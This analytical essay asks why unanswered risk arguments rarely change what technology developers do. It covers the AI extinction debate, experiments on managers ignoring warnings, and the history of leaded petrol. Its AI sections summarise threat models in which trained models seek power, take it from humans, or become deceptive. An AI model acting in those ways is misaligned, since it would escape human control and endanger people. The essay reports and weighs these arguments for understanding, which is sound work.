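# Why unrebutted risk arguments so rarely change the decisions of technology developers

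## What counts as an unanswered argument and as a changed decision

A risk argument is an explicit chain of reasons to think a technology will or may cause serious harm. The technology's developer is whoever decides whether to build or release it, which may be a company, a laboratory or a funder. Scientists, employees and outside critics have put risk arguments to the makers of leaded petrol, to biologists who alter microbes, to social media companies and, most recently, to artificial intelligence companies. In many of these disputes, nobody showed the argument to be mistaken, and the developer carried on. Developers do sometimes stop, so the claim that these arguments rarely change decisions needs separate evidence.

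The complaint is now loudest in AI. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Critics argue that nobody knows how to keep such systems under human control and that the result could be human extinction. They say no leading company has published a full reply showing where this argument fails, yet development continues. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small" and rejected a halt to development. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, objected on December 2 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it".

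The complaint that risk arguments go unanswered is too strong if taken literally. In August 2022 eight members of the alignment team at Google's laboratory DeepMind, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, responded to more than forty arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people in every area. The arguments came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic critics. The team published its responses as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, with a note that the opinions were personal and not DeepMind's. Three years later Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), of the small AI company Mechanize, answered Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They wrote that they picked the book because "there is no standard argument to respond to",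 which does make it difficult to reply in full.

DeepMind also published a paper on AGI safety in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), its strategy concentrates on preventing misuse and identifying dangerous capabilities early. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told the magazine that the effort was admirable but that "much more is needed". Such a plan takes the danger as given and proposes measures against it, rather than identifying a flaw in the critics' case. The critics can therefore still make the narrower complaint that, although individual employees and one small firm have argued with them in detail, no leading company has done so in its own name.

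### Unrebutted, sound, believed, acted on

An argument is unrebutted if no reply has shown that one of its premises is false or one of its inferences is weak. This describes the state of a debate, which a single good paper can change. An argument is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion, whether or not anybody has examined it. Many unsound arguments stay unrebutted because nobody thinks they are worth answering, and a developer may have good grounds for setting aside even an argument it cannot refute.

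A developer believes a risk argument if the people in charge accept its conclusion, or at least think it has a serious probability of being true. The developer acts on the argument if the argument changes what it builds or releases. An argument is unheeded if the developer has had the chance to consider it and goes on as before.

AI companies have continued to build AI even though some of their own leaders and researchers think it could be catastrophic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who led alignment science at the company, publicly agreed, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Hubinger put the risk above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.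 Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20% and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

The writer Cal Newport does not accept that these people can mean what they say. In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), he argues that if the companies truly believe in the danger, the only morally valid response is to stop at once and try to stop every other laboratory too. If they do not believe in it, he argues, they are frightening millions of people for the benefit of a few shareholders. Newport may be right about what believers ought to do, but his argument is a poor way to find out what the companies believe. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) points out that the leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that researchers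 outside the companies share the worry. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

A risk argument can also show that a technology is dangerous without showing that its developers should stop. That conclusion takes further premises, for instance that stopping would lower the danger and that nobody can build the technology safely. Amodei denies both. He thinks that a halt is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not get there first, and that safe development is possible ("if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop"). Even if these reasons are poor, someone who holds them can accept the risk argument and continue without contradiction. The DeepMind team ran into a similar problem in 2022. Its members often agreed with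 one of Yudkowsky's arguments as stated but disagreed about how much it mattered for the overall risk, and the team conceded in its summary that it would have been better to score the two separately.

### Two ways to defeat an argument

Most arguments about technology rest on what the philosopher John Pollock calls prima facie reasons, which create a presumption in favour of a conclusion. Further information can overturn that presumption, and in *Justification and Defeat* Pollock distinguishes two ways this can happen. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to deny the conclusion. For example, if a neighbour tells a passenger that the last bus leaves at eleven, but the timetable at the stop lists it at ten, the passenger has a reason to think the neighbour is wrong.

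An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that P supports Q, but not a reason to think Q is false. In Pollock's example, an object looks red to someone who knows that red lights are shining on it. Red light can make things of other colours look red, so the object's appearance is no longer good evidence that it is red. But the lighting is no reason to think the object isn't red, since red things also look red in red light.

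One can also attack an argument by denying a premise, and *Pollock's Conception of Defeasible Reasoning and the Criticism of Arguments* (2020) argues more generally that the scheme omits some important forms of criticism. People ordinarily call any successful reply a rebuttal, and "unrebutted" here follows that usage, so an argument that someone has successfully undercut no longer counts as unrebutted. But a rebutting reply gives a developer grounds for thinking the technology safe, while an undercutting one only removes a ground for thinking it dangerous.

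The most detailed replies from senior people at the leading AI companies are mostly undercutting. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei disputes the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI seek power. The argument is roughly that developers train a model on a great variety of tasks, and gaining power helps with nearly all of them, so the model learns to seek power in general and eventually takes it from humans. Amodei calls this a "vague conceptual argument" that pessimists mistake for definitive proof. Among other things, it assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models inherit a wide range of humanlike "personas" from human writing.

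If Amodei is right about that, the inference fails, but the models may still be unsafe. He accepts a more moderate version of the argument, in which models already behave in strange ways that nobody intended, some of that behaviour will be persistent and some destructive, and a very capable system that behaved this way could endanger everyone. He calls misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening".

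Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety at Google DeepMind, expressed a similar view in an interview with Wiblin in December 2025. Shah knows of no argument strong enough to make catastrophic misalignment the expected outcome. He responded to the fear that training will make models deceptive by noting that companies were then running reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it, over periods of at most a week. That should teach a model to seek quick rewards, and does little to encourage goals that take years. Shah still finds the arguments suggestive enough to justify much work, including his own.

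The argument that AI will cause catastrophe by default should therefore be judged separately from the argument that it may well do so. There are undercutting replies to the first, though the critics dispute them. Nobody has rebutted the second, and senior people at the companies affirm it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, considers the second enough reason to take AI safety seriously. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes that there is nothing to worry about, and finds that many "no worry" arguments are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning. Only evidence of safety could meet that demand, and an undercutting reply provides none. Whether a developer has to meet it depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

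### What counts as a changed decision

A developer changes its decision when it stops, delays or alters what it builds or releases. Commissioning a study, setting up a committee, publishing a statement of concern and calling for regulation do not count, because a developer can do all of them and still release the same product on the same day. Any of them may lead to a changed decision later.

In the best-known example, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to discuss the scientific evidence against smoking. They decided to ask for more research instead of fighting the findings directly (Kayser-Bril, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, 2026). Statements of concern have a different weakness, since the people who make them can easily drop them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged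 senators in 2023 to introduce federal licensing and outside audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) record of what company leaders have said about extreme risk. He later told lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

Some cases are hard to classify. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But he specified that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Outside evaluation is a procedure, and it would be part of a changed decision if Anthropic held back a model because of something the evaluators found. It can also be hard to establish why a decision changed, because a company that delays a product for commercial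 or technical reasons may prefer to attribute the delay to caution.

### The steps between a warning and a decision

A warning has to pass through several steps before it changes a decision. The steps need not come in a fixed order, and one office may handle several at once.

1. Reception. Somebody with influence over the project has to hear the warning and recognise it as one. It may never reach that person, or the person may distrust the messenger.
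2. Proof. Some rule, often unspoken, settles who must supply evidence and how strong it must be. If critics have to prove a harm that only years of use could reveal, the warning stops here.
3. Scope. Whoever sets the agenda decides which questions are open for discussion. A warning that falls outside it gets no answer at all, good or bad.
4. Procedure. The warning goes to a committee or a formal review. The danger at this point is that the review ends in a report or an approval and everyone regards the matter as closed.
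5. Authority. Those who accept the warning need the power to act on it, and the researchers who found the problem can often do no more than recommend.
6. Costs and benefits. The people who do have the power weigh what stopping would cost them. They may decide to go on if most of the harm would fall on others, or if they expect a competitor to build the same thing anyway.

An argument can fail at any of these points without anyone finding a flaw in it or opposing it. Shah told Wiblin that a model like Google's Gemini must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and that a change made for safety can unexpectedly interfere with others. The company therefore manages only a few safety changes at a time, and Shah advises outsiders to think of it as "apathetic" rather than hostile. Persuading the chief executive is not enough either. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*,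 a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, warns governments against plans that depend on Altman's consent, partly because Altman "doesn't have the power to save the world". A chief executive who tried to close the company might lose the job, and rival companies would remain.

Four historical cases show the middle steps in detail. From the 1920s American companies sold leaded petrol while public-health scientists warned of slow poisoning, and the dispute was mainly about who had to prove what. In 1975 biologists at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and kept wider questions such as biological weapons off the agenda. In response to warnings about gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease, the United States government paused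 funding and then introduced a review procedure. At Facebook, company researchers found signs that Instagram was harming some teenagers, but other people made the decisions about the product.

### Silence as evidence

Critics sometimes treat a company's silence as a confession that it has no answer. Defenders draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that work continues: the developers and their families would die with everyone else, so they must have an answer. Both inferences are weak, and Bayes' rule shows why. The odds that an argument is right, once a company has stayed silent, equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio:

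P(silence if the argument is right) / P(silence if the argument is wrong)

A company's silence is strong evidence about whether a risk argument is right only if silence is much more likely in one case than in the other. A company has obvious reasons to keep quiet when its critics are right. Even when they are wrong, its lawyers may not want it to discuss mass death in public, a reply would give the critics publicity, and usually no law or customer demands one. Suppose an observer gives the argument a 10% chance of being right, and thinks the company would stay silent with probability 90% if the argument is right and 80% if it is wrong. Silence is then 1.125 times as likely if the argument is right, so the observer should raise the 10% estimate to about 11%.

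The same calculation applies to continued development. Many developers at the AI companies accept the argument and carry on, as do those who reject it, so carrying on is very weak evidence that a developer rejects it. A reply that makes testable claims is far more informative. Researchers can test whether models really pursue a single goal, or how training on longer tasks affects them, and the results could support or weaken either side's case.

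## How decision-makers receive warnings: the experimental evidence

Managers ignore warnings even about ordinary problems such as late software projects, which are the subject of most research on how people receive warnings. Around 2000, information systems researchers Mark Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed auditors who monitored software projects for companies. Many had told managers that a project was in serious trouble, but the project continued. One auditor kept writing reports until the managers took the auditor out to lunch, said thank you and ended the job. Keil and Robey called the managers' reaction the deaf effect.

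In *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009), the term "deaf effect" covers managers who do not hear bad news, those who ignore it and those who overrule it. These responses are less alike than the shared term suggests, because a manager who overrules a warning may have understood it fully and decided that launching on time was worth the risk.

Interviews with auditors give only the auditors' side. Some of the projects they warned about may have deserved to continue, and people tend to remember the occasions when nobody listened to them. In an experiment, a researcher can give every participant the same warning about the same project and vary who delivers it.

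### Who brings the bad news

Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, asked 105 undergraduates to play the leader of a software project who had just received a report of serious problems while management was pressing for a launch. Each student had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it for further testing. Cuellar varied whether the report's writer was credible and whether reporting on projects was part of the writer's job. The students also answered questions about how risky the launch seemed and how willing they were to take risks in general.

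Students were more willing to hold the system back when they thought the report was relevant, and they thought it more relevant when it came from a credible person whose job was to report. Their perception of the risk and their appetite for it also affected the decision. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) had already found that the reporter's credibility and gender affected how relevant the message seemed.

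*The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) reports similar results from another laboratory experiment. Participants ignored warnings from people who lacked credibility or had no duty to report. Men saw less risk than women did and were more willing to take it, so they more often continued the project. Cuellar's 2009 dissertation, which covers three experiments and a case study, adds two conditions that make the deaf effect more common: an illusion of control, in which managers overestimate their power over the project's outcome, and a workplace that people see as highly political.

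An outside critic of a technology company has no assigned duty to report on its products, and the company may well dispute the critic's credibility. These experiments suggest that the company will give little consideration to such a critic's argument, however good it is.

### Partner or opponent

Later experiments focused on the relationship between the messenger and the manager. Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative partner or opponent*, ran two experiments in which the warning came from either a collaborative partner or an opponent. Participants who heard it from a partner thought the warning more relevant, saw more risk in the project and were less willing to continue it. The difference was smaller when the researchers described the possible outcomes as losses instead of gains, and larger when participants felt firmly in control of the project.

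Two follow-up experiments show how large the difference can be. In both, the participant plays a senior vice-president at an insurance company who has inherited a project called PENSION-VIEW. The company expects to gain 60 million euros if it is first to market with a reliable system, and nothing if the system is late or proves unreliable in its first month. Shortly before the launch, an internal auditor, Mr Johnson, reports serious weaknesses in the testing and advises the participant to redirect the project. Some participants read that Johnson has long helped project teams succeed and that management treats him as a trusted partner. Others read that he works against the teams, embarrasses project owners and is "not to be trusted".

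*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* reports an experiment with 93 accounting students in Belgium, 78 of whom gave usable answers. The standardised coefficient for hearing from a partner was −0.414. Because the two groups were nearly equal in size, this means students who heard from a partner were about 0.8 of a standard deviation less willing to continue, which psychologists would usually call a large effect.

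The same experiment tested whether support from the executive board helps auditors. Half the students read that the board personally followed up on audit recommendations, and the other half read that it ignored them. On average, this made no difference. Strong support helped an auditor the students saw as an opponent, but it seemed to make them less receptive to one they saw as a partner. The second result is surprising, and with only 78 students in the experiment, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

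*Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect* reports an experiment with 171 Belgian students in which some warnings added that most fellow project owners redirect their projects in these circumstances. Receiving the warning from a partner again had a large effect (−0.441). Mentioning fellow owners had a smaller effect (−0.150), and only when the warning came from a partner. The analysis covers only 103 of the students, partly because it excludes 44 who could not correctly recall whether the warning had mentioned fellow owners. The students who remembered the mention may also have been the ones it impressed, so the estimate of its effect is less reliable than the estimate for partners.

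A manager who depends on the auditor's word has some reason to discount an opponent's warning, even though the weaknesses in the testing are the same whoever finds them. The participants were therefore not necessarily irrational. Suppose that 20% of projects are in real trouble, and that partners and opponents both flag 90% of those. Partners also flag 15% of sound projects, and opponents flag 60% of them. A partner's warning then raises the probability of trouble from 20% to 60%, while an opponent's warning raises it only to 27%.

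The auditor's hostility is what Pollock calls an undercutting defeater, and it weakens only the part of the warning that depends on trusting the auditor. Johnson's complaint was about testing procedures, which someone else could have inspected. A risk argument likewise states its reasons, so a developer can examine it without trusting the critic. The experiments suggest that many people will not do this when the critic is an opponent.

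Most participants were students with little or no management experience, but this may matter less than it seems. Nuijten and colleagues found the same pattern among students and practitioners. When researchers later gave the pension case to 88 American managers with an average of 18 years of work experience, they too were less willing to continue after a warning from a partner.

A more serious limitation concerns who is harmed if the warning is right. In the pension case, a vice-president who wrongly ignores the auditor damages their own project. When a company sells a product that slowly poisons the public, most of the harm falls on other people. Its managers would probably be even harder to warn, but none of these experiments tests this. The auditor also describes an ordinary fault that more work could fix, whereas some risk arguments concern events that have never happened, and the only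 remedy proposed is to stop.

### Escalation and motivated reasoning

The deaf effect is one cause of escalation of commitment, in which people keep putting money and effort into a failing course of action. Escalation affects 30–40% of information technology projects, according to the *Nudging* chapter. It can also cause the deaf effect, because someone who has defended a project for years has more to lose by admitting that the critics are right.

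Barry Staw showed the role of personal responsibility in a 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students played an executive at a company with two divisions. Some chose which division would get research money, while for others another executive had already chosen. All of them then learned whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a second sum between the two. Students gave the most to a division when they had chosen it themselves and it had then done badly. There can be good reasons to support a struggling division, but they apply equally when someone else chose it, so the extra money from students who had made the choice themselves looks like an attempt to justify it.

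The vice-president in the pension case inherits the project and has no earlier choice to defend. If Staw's result carries over, a founder who has staked a career on a technology should respond less to warnings than the students did. Much smaller influences can matter too. Benschop (2016) reports experiments in which a project's name alone increased escalation.

Motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence more harshly when its conclusion is unwelcome, does not require an earlier decision. In *Motivated Inference* (1987), the psychologist Ziva Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Caffeine consumption made no such difference among men, or among women when the article described the danger as mild. Heavy consumers might have had other reasons for doubt, such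 as years of good health, but those would have applied to the mild version too.

Kunda's readers could doubt the medical claim because they had no way to check it. Arguments about a technology that does not yet exist are at least as open to doubt. A developer whose salary and reputation depend on that technology may, without noticing, set a higher standard for the argument against it. Critics can have motives too, since some have built careers on the danger, so having a motive does not show which side is reasoning badly. Motivated reasoning also cannot explain the conduct of people such as Hubinger, who have worked at AI companies without persuading themselves that the danger is small.

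### Warnings that nobody sends

Decision-makers may also receive no warning because the people who know about a problem stay silent. Some of the auditors Keil and Robey interviewed felt it was their job to blow the whistle, but others had kept quiet about projects they knew were in trouble. A junior auditor thought that telling an executive vice-president to cancel a favourite project would be career suicide. Another had lost a job for speaking up before and, with a house and a family to support, would not do it again.

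The reluctance to report bad news is called the "mum effect". An experiment in *Overcoming the mum effect in IT project reporting* (2006) found that people's willingness to report bad news depended partly on whether they could shift the blame for it. *Organizational silence and whistle-blowing on IT projects* (2009) found that a climate of silence, in which staff believe that raising problems is useless or dangerous, made people less willing to report them.

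From outside, an organisation whose staff withhold warnings looks much like one whose managers ignore them, because the project continues in both cases. The remedies differ, since legal protection for whistleblowers may bring out warnings that staff would otherwise withhold, but it does not make executives listen. Ignoring warnings can also lead staff to withhold them, because they have little reason to risk their jobs telling managers something they will ignore. Withheld warnings are at most part of the explanation for the disputes over social media and AI, because employees of Meta and several AI companies have sent warnings, some of them in public.

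### Argument and belief about AI risk

The software experiments measure whether people act on a warning, while a smaller body of research examines whether arguments about AI change what people believe. Many experts may never have properly encountered the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about two-thirds of them academics, on how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to protect itself and pursue certain other subgoals. This idea is closely related to the power-seeking argument that Amodei disputes. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

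Experts who knew the ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

The survey only weakly supports this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation may also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. The sample included professional safety researchers, who are both well informed and worried, and only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied.

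Field also tested whether reading an argument changed people's views. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short passage and rated the statements again. Some read the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI. Others read a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not establish that the passages had any effect. Only 87 people reached this stage, divided among four passages, so the survey could easily have missed a modest change. Its results still make it unlikely that a few minutes' reading would transform expert opinion.

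The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a much longer attempt. In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups exchanged arguments and looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would most change their minds. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. By their own estimates, the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

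*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents the project as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. Dylan Matthews, who covered the project for Vox, concluded that the disagreement cannot be due to a lack of information or of exposure to other views. If it were, he reasoned, the participants would have changed their views more, since they had so much of both. Because there were only 22 participants, his conclusion holds better for committed forecasters than for people in general. Still, the superforecasters had no AI company to protect and no project of their own to justify. Their case suggests that people with little stake in rejecting a risk argument can hear it at length and remain unconvinced.

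The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being, over the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on discussions of AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces disagreement about existential risk to different causal premises. People can know the other side's argument well and still disagree about such premises.

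Events might settle some of these disagreements. The collaboration grew out of a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, and in September 2025 a follow-up compared that tournament's short-term predictions with the outcomes. Both specialists and superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress, according to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI systems went on to achieve. But the same guide attributes the dispute over extinction mainly to how each side weighs the record of past technologies, which have rarely caused catastrophes, against the features that make AI unusual. A sceptic who was wrong about the speed of progress can therefore still judge the danger by past technologies.

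## Who must prove what: leaded petrol

Someone who takes a warning seriously still has to judge whether it is strong enough to act on. The burden of proof determines whether those who allege harm or those who claim safety must make their case, and the standard of proof determines how strong that case has to be. In a criminal trial both rules favour the defendant, because people generally think it is worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. No law set either rule for leaded petrol when it went on sale in the United States in 1923. Its makers and critics argued about both at a 1925 conference. The makers got roughly the rules they wanted, and Americans could buy the fuel for their cars until the end of 1995.

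### On sale before the tests

Petrol engines of the time wasted most of their fuel. An engine gets more work out of each gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark, but ordinary petrol then burns too violently, which drivers hear as a knock. From 1916 Charles Kettering and Thomas Midgley of General Motors looked for an additive to stop the knock. The US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925) records Kettering saying that iodine worked at about 3% of the fuel and aniline at about 2%. On 9 December 1921 the laboratory discovered that tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knock at about one part in 1,300. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a penny's worth treated a gallon, and that Midgley calculated the company could make about $36 million a year.

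In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust from exhausts would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the official response through government files. One official proposed experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would reveal any risk. He suggested relying on the industry for data. When the Surgeon General, who heads the service, asked the chemical company du Pont about the danger, Midgley replied that no experimental data existed yet, but that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect.

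Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, and its makers had needed no permission to sell it. From then on, anyone who wanted them to stop had to give a reason, so the critics effectively bore the burden of proof, although nobody had decided that they should.

General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust from leaded petrol on animals. By August 1924 the contract let the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey, approve the results before publication. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, thought the experiment could not show whether the exhaust was dangerous because, he wrote, the researchers blew so much air through the animals' chamber that dust never built up as it would in a garage (Henderson, 1925). He suggested running the exhaust for several weeks and then making the animals live in the dust. In the same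 exchange of letters, Alice Hamilton, Harvard's specialist in industrial poisons, pointed out that General Motors had started selling the lead additive without waiting for the results.

In late October 1924, five workers died at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, where they had been making concentrated tetraethyl lead. Another 35 of the 49 people in the unit suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. It soon emerged that the additive had also killed workers at two other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl corporation suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference for 20 May.

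The deaths proved that the concentrated liquid could kill, but they provided little evidence about the diluted fuel. Better ventilation and machinery could protect factory workers. It was harder to determine whether small amounts of lead dust, spread through every city for years, would slowly poison the public.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming opened by explaining that no federal law let his service restrict the additive, even if it proved harmful. Henderson replied that this would not be so if petrol were a food, because the law already protected people from dangerous foods.

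Henderson then estimated the risk from data on exhaust gases. A man in a busy New York street breathes 4,000 to 5,000 litres of air in ten hours. Henderson had found that one part in 10,000 of that air was carbon monoxide, so the man would inhale 0.4 to 0.5 litres of the gas. A car burning leaded petrol would emit about a milligram of lead with every 0.8 litres of carbon monoxide, so he would also inhale roughly half a milligram of lead a day. One authority believed that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning. Henderson's estimate was high because he had assumed that all the lead left the engine, and he had no cases of poisoning from street air. But painters and printers already carried lead in their bodies, so even a small addition could be too much for them.

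Hamilton stressed that lead accumulates slowly and that its early symptoms are easy to miss. A factory could take precautions, she said, "but how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged the chemists to find something else and reminded them that Britain had replaced a poisonous aircraft varnish during the war after 12 deaths.

Robert Kehoe, a University of Cincinnati physician whom General Motors had hired to study the poisonings, answered for the industry. He promised that distribution would stop at once if anyone could show an actual hazard to the public, but said that a material so valuable for saving fuel should not be "thrown into the discard on the basis of opinions". Frank Howard, who spoke for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof, not fear, could justify giving it up.

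Two other physicians wanted the opposite rule. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all the country's petrol would scatter about 50,000 tons of lead a year. He was not certain this would poison anyone, but thought the makers must first prove it would not. M. DeM. Touart, who had treated survivors of Bayway, wanted the fuel off the market until somebody conclusively showed it to be safe.

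Both sides said they wanted facts, but they disagreed about what should happen until they had them. Pennsylvania's head of industrial hygiene objected to the critics' position, arguing that a committee could learn how leaded petrol affected filling-station workers only if filling stations went on selling it. Haven Emerson, professor of public health at Columbia, answered that researchers could supply a few garages for tests without reopening all retail sales.

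Emerson and New York State's health commissioner had drafted a resolution calling for an expert committee and a halt to sales until the committee reported. Howard objected "most strenuously" to the second part. The company's president complained that it sounded like a threat, since the company had already stopped voluntarily. The final version called for the committee and endorsed "as wise" the company's decision to suspend sales temporarily. Neither version would have had legal force, but the new wording left the decision about resuming sales with the company.

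Sales of leaded petrol stayed suspended until 1926, so the makers did change their decision for about a year. Henderson and others had been warning them since 1922, but those warnings had not stopped sales. The deaths, the newspaper coverage and the city bans are more likely to have caused the suspension than the argument about street dust.

### The committee's study of 252 men

The conference had asked for a report by January 1926. The committee's seven members, drawn from universities and a state health board, decided that they could learn more in that time from people who had already used the fuel than from new experiments. They chose south-western Ohio, where leaded petrol had been on sale longest. Government doctors examined 252 men and tested their faeces for lead and their blood for stippled red cells, a sign that the body has absorbed lead. Only the doctor who recorded each man's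 work history knew which group he belonged to. The Surgeon General's committee (1926) reported these results:

| Group | Men | Share with more than 0.3 mg of lead per gram of ash in faeces |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 6% |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | 2% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | 6% |
| Garage and filling-station workers, leaded petrol | 57 | 15% |
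| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | 83% |

Drivers who used leaded petrol showed no sign of absorbing more lead than other drivers. Garage workers who handled it absorbed somewhat more, but none had recognisable lead poisoning after a typical exposure of about two years. The committee saw "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. A second conference unanimously adopted the report on 19 January 1926. The US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926) lists Hamilton among those who attended.

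The study was well designed for its day, with control groups and examiners who did not know who had been exposed, but it could detect little besides severe and common harm. The doctors found no poisoning among 134 exposed men. Even if 2.2% of such men had been poisoned, a sample of 134 would have contained no cases about one time in twenty. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour organisation, had counted some 767,000 drivers, garage workers and others who would work with the fuel or its exhaust. At a rate of 2.2%, about 17,000 of them would be poisoned, and the study could not rule this out. It also included no women or children, and nobody with more than about three years of exposure.

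The committee warned that wider use of leaded petrol might create new conditions, and that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead causes poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". It said the investigation must continue and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress to fund it.

The Public Health Service never carried out that follow-up investigation, but the country continued to rely on the committee's provisional judgement. Kehoe, Thamann and colleagues argued in *A Study of the Health Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use of Ethyl Gasoline* (1928) that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further work under the service's supervision. Their own study found no evidence of a hazard.

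### How the Kehoe rule worked

Kehoe's position, which historians call the Kehoe rule, was that a product should stay in use until somebody proves actual harm. The rule places the burden of proof on critics and sets a high standard. Later developers have taken similar positions, including Mark Zuckerberg, who wanted clearer evidence of harm before restricting features on Instagram.

Suppose that using a product brings a benefit B and, with probability p, the critics are right that it also does harm H. Continuing to use it has an expected value of B − pH, so someone who counts both the benefit and the harm should stop once p exceeds B/H. If the harm would be five times as large as the benefit, any probability above 20% is enough. The Kehoe rule is unusual because it requires p to come close to 100% however large H is.

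The rule does the least damage when a harm appears quickly. The plant at Bayway ran for about two months before people died there and the state closed it. But the slow effects of low doses show up only in large studies that run for years, as David Edsall, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, told the 1925 conference. Until somebody paid for such studies, the critics could not meet the standard, and the public kept breathing the lead.

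For the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. According to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998), the industry built Kehoe a laboratory in Cincinnati and paid his whole salary except for a dollar a year from the university. Kehoe, who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, wrote to his university's president that the laboratory was then the only source of new information on safe levels of lead for workers and the public.

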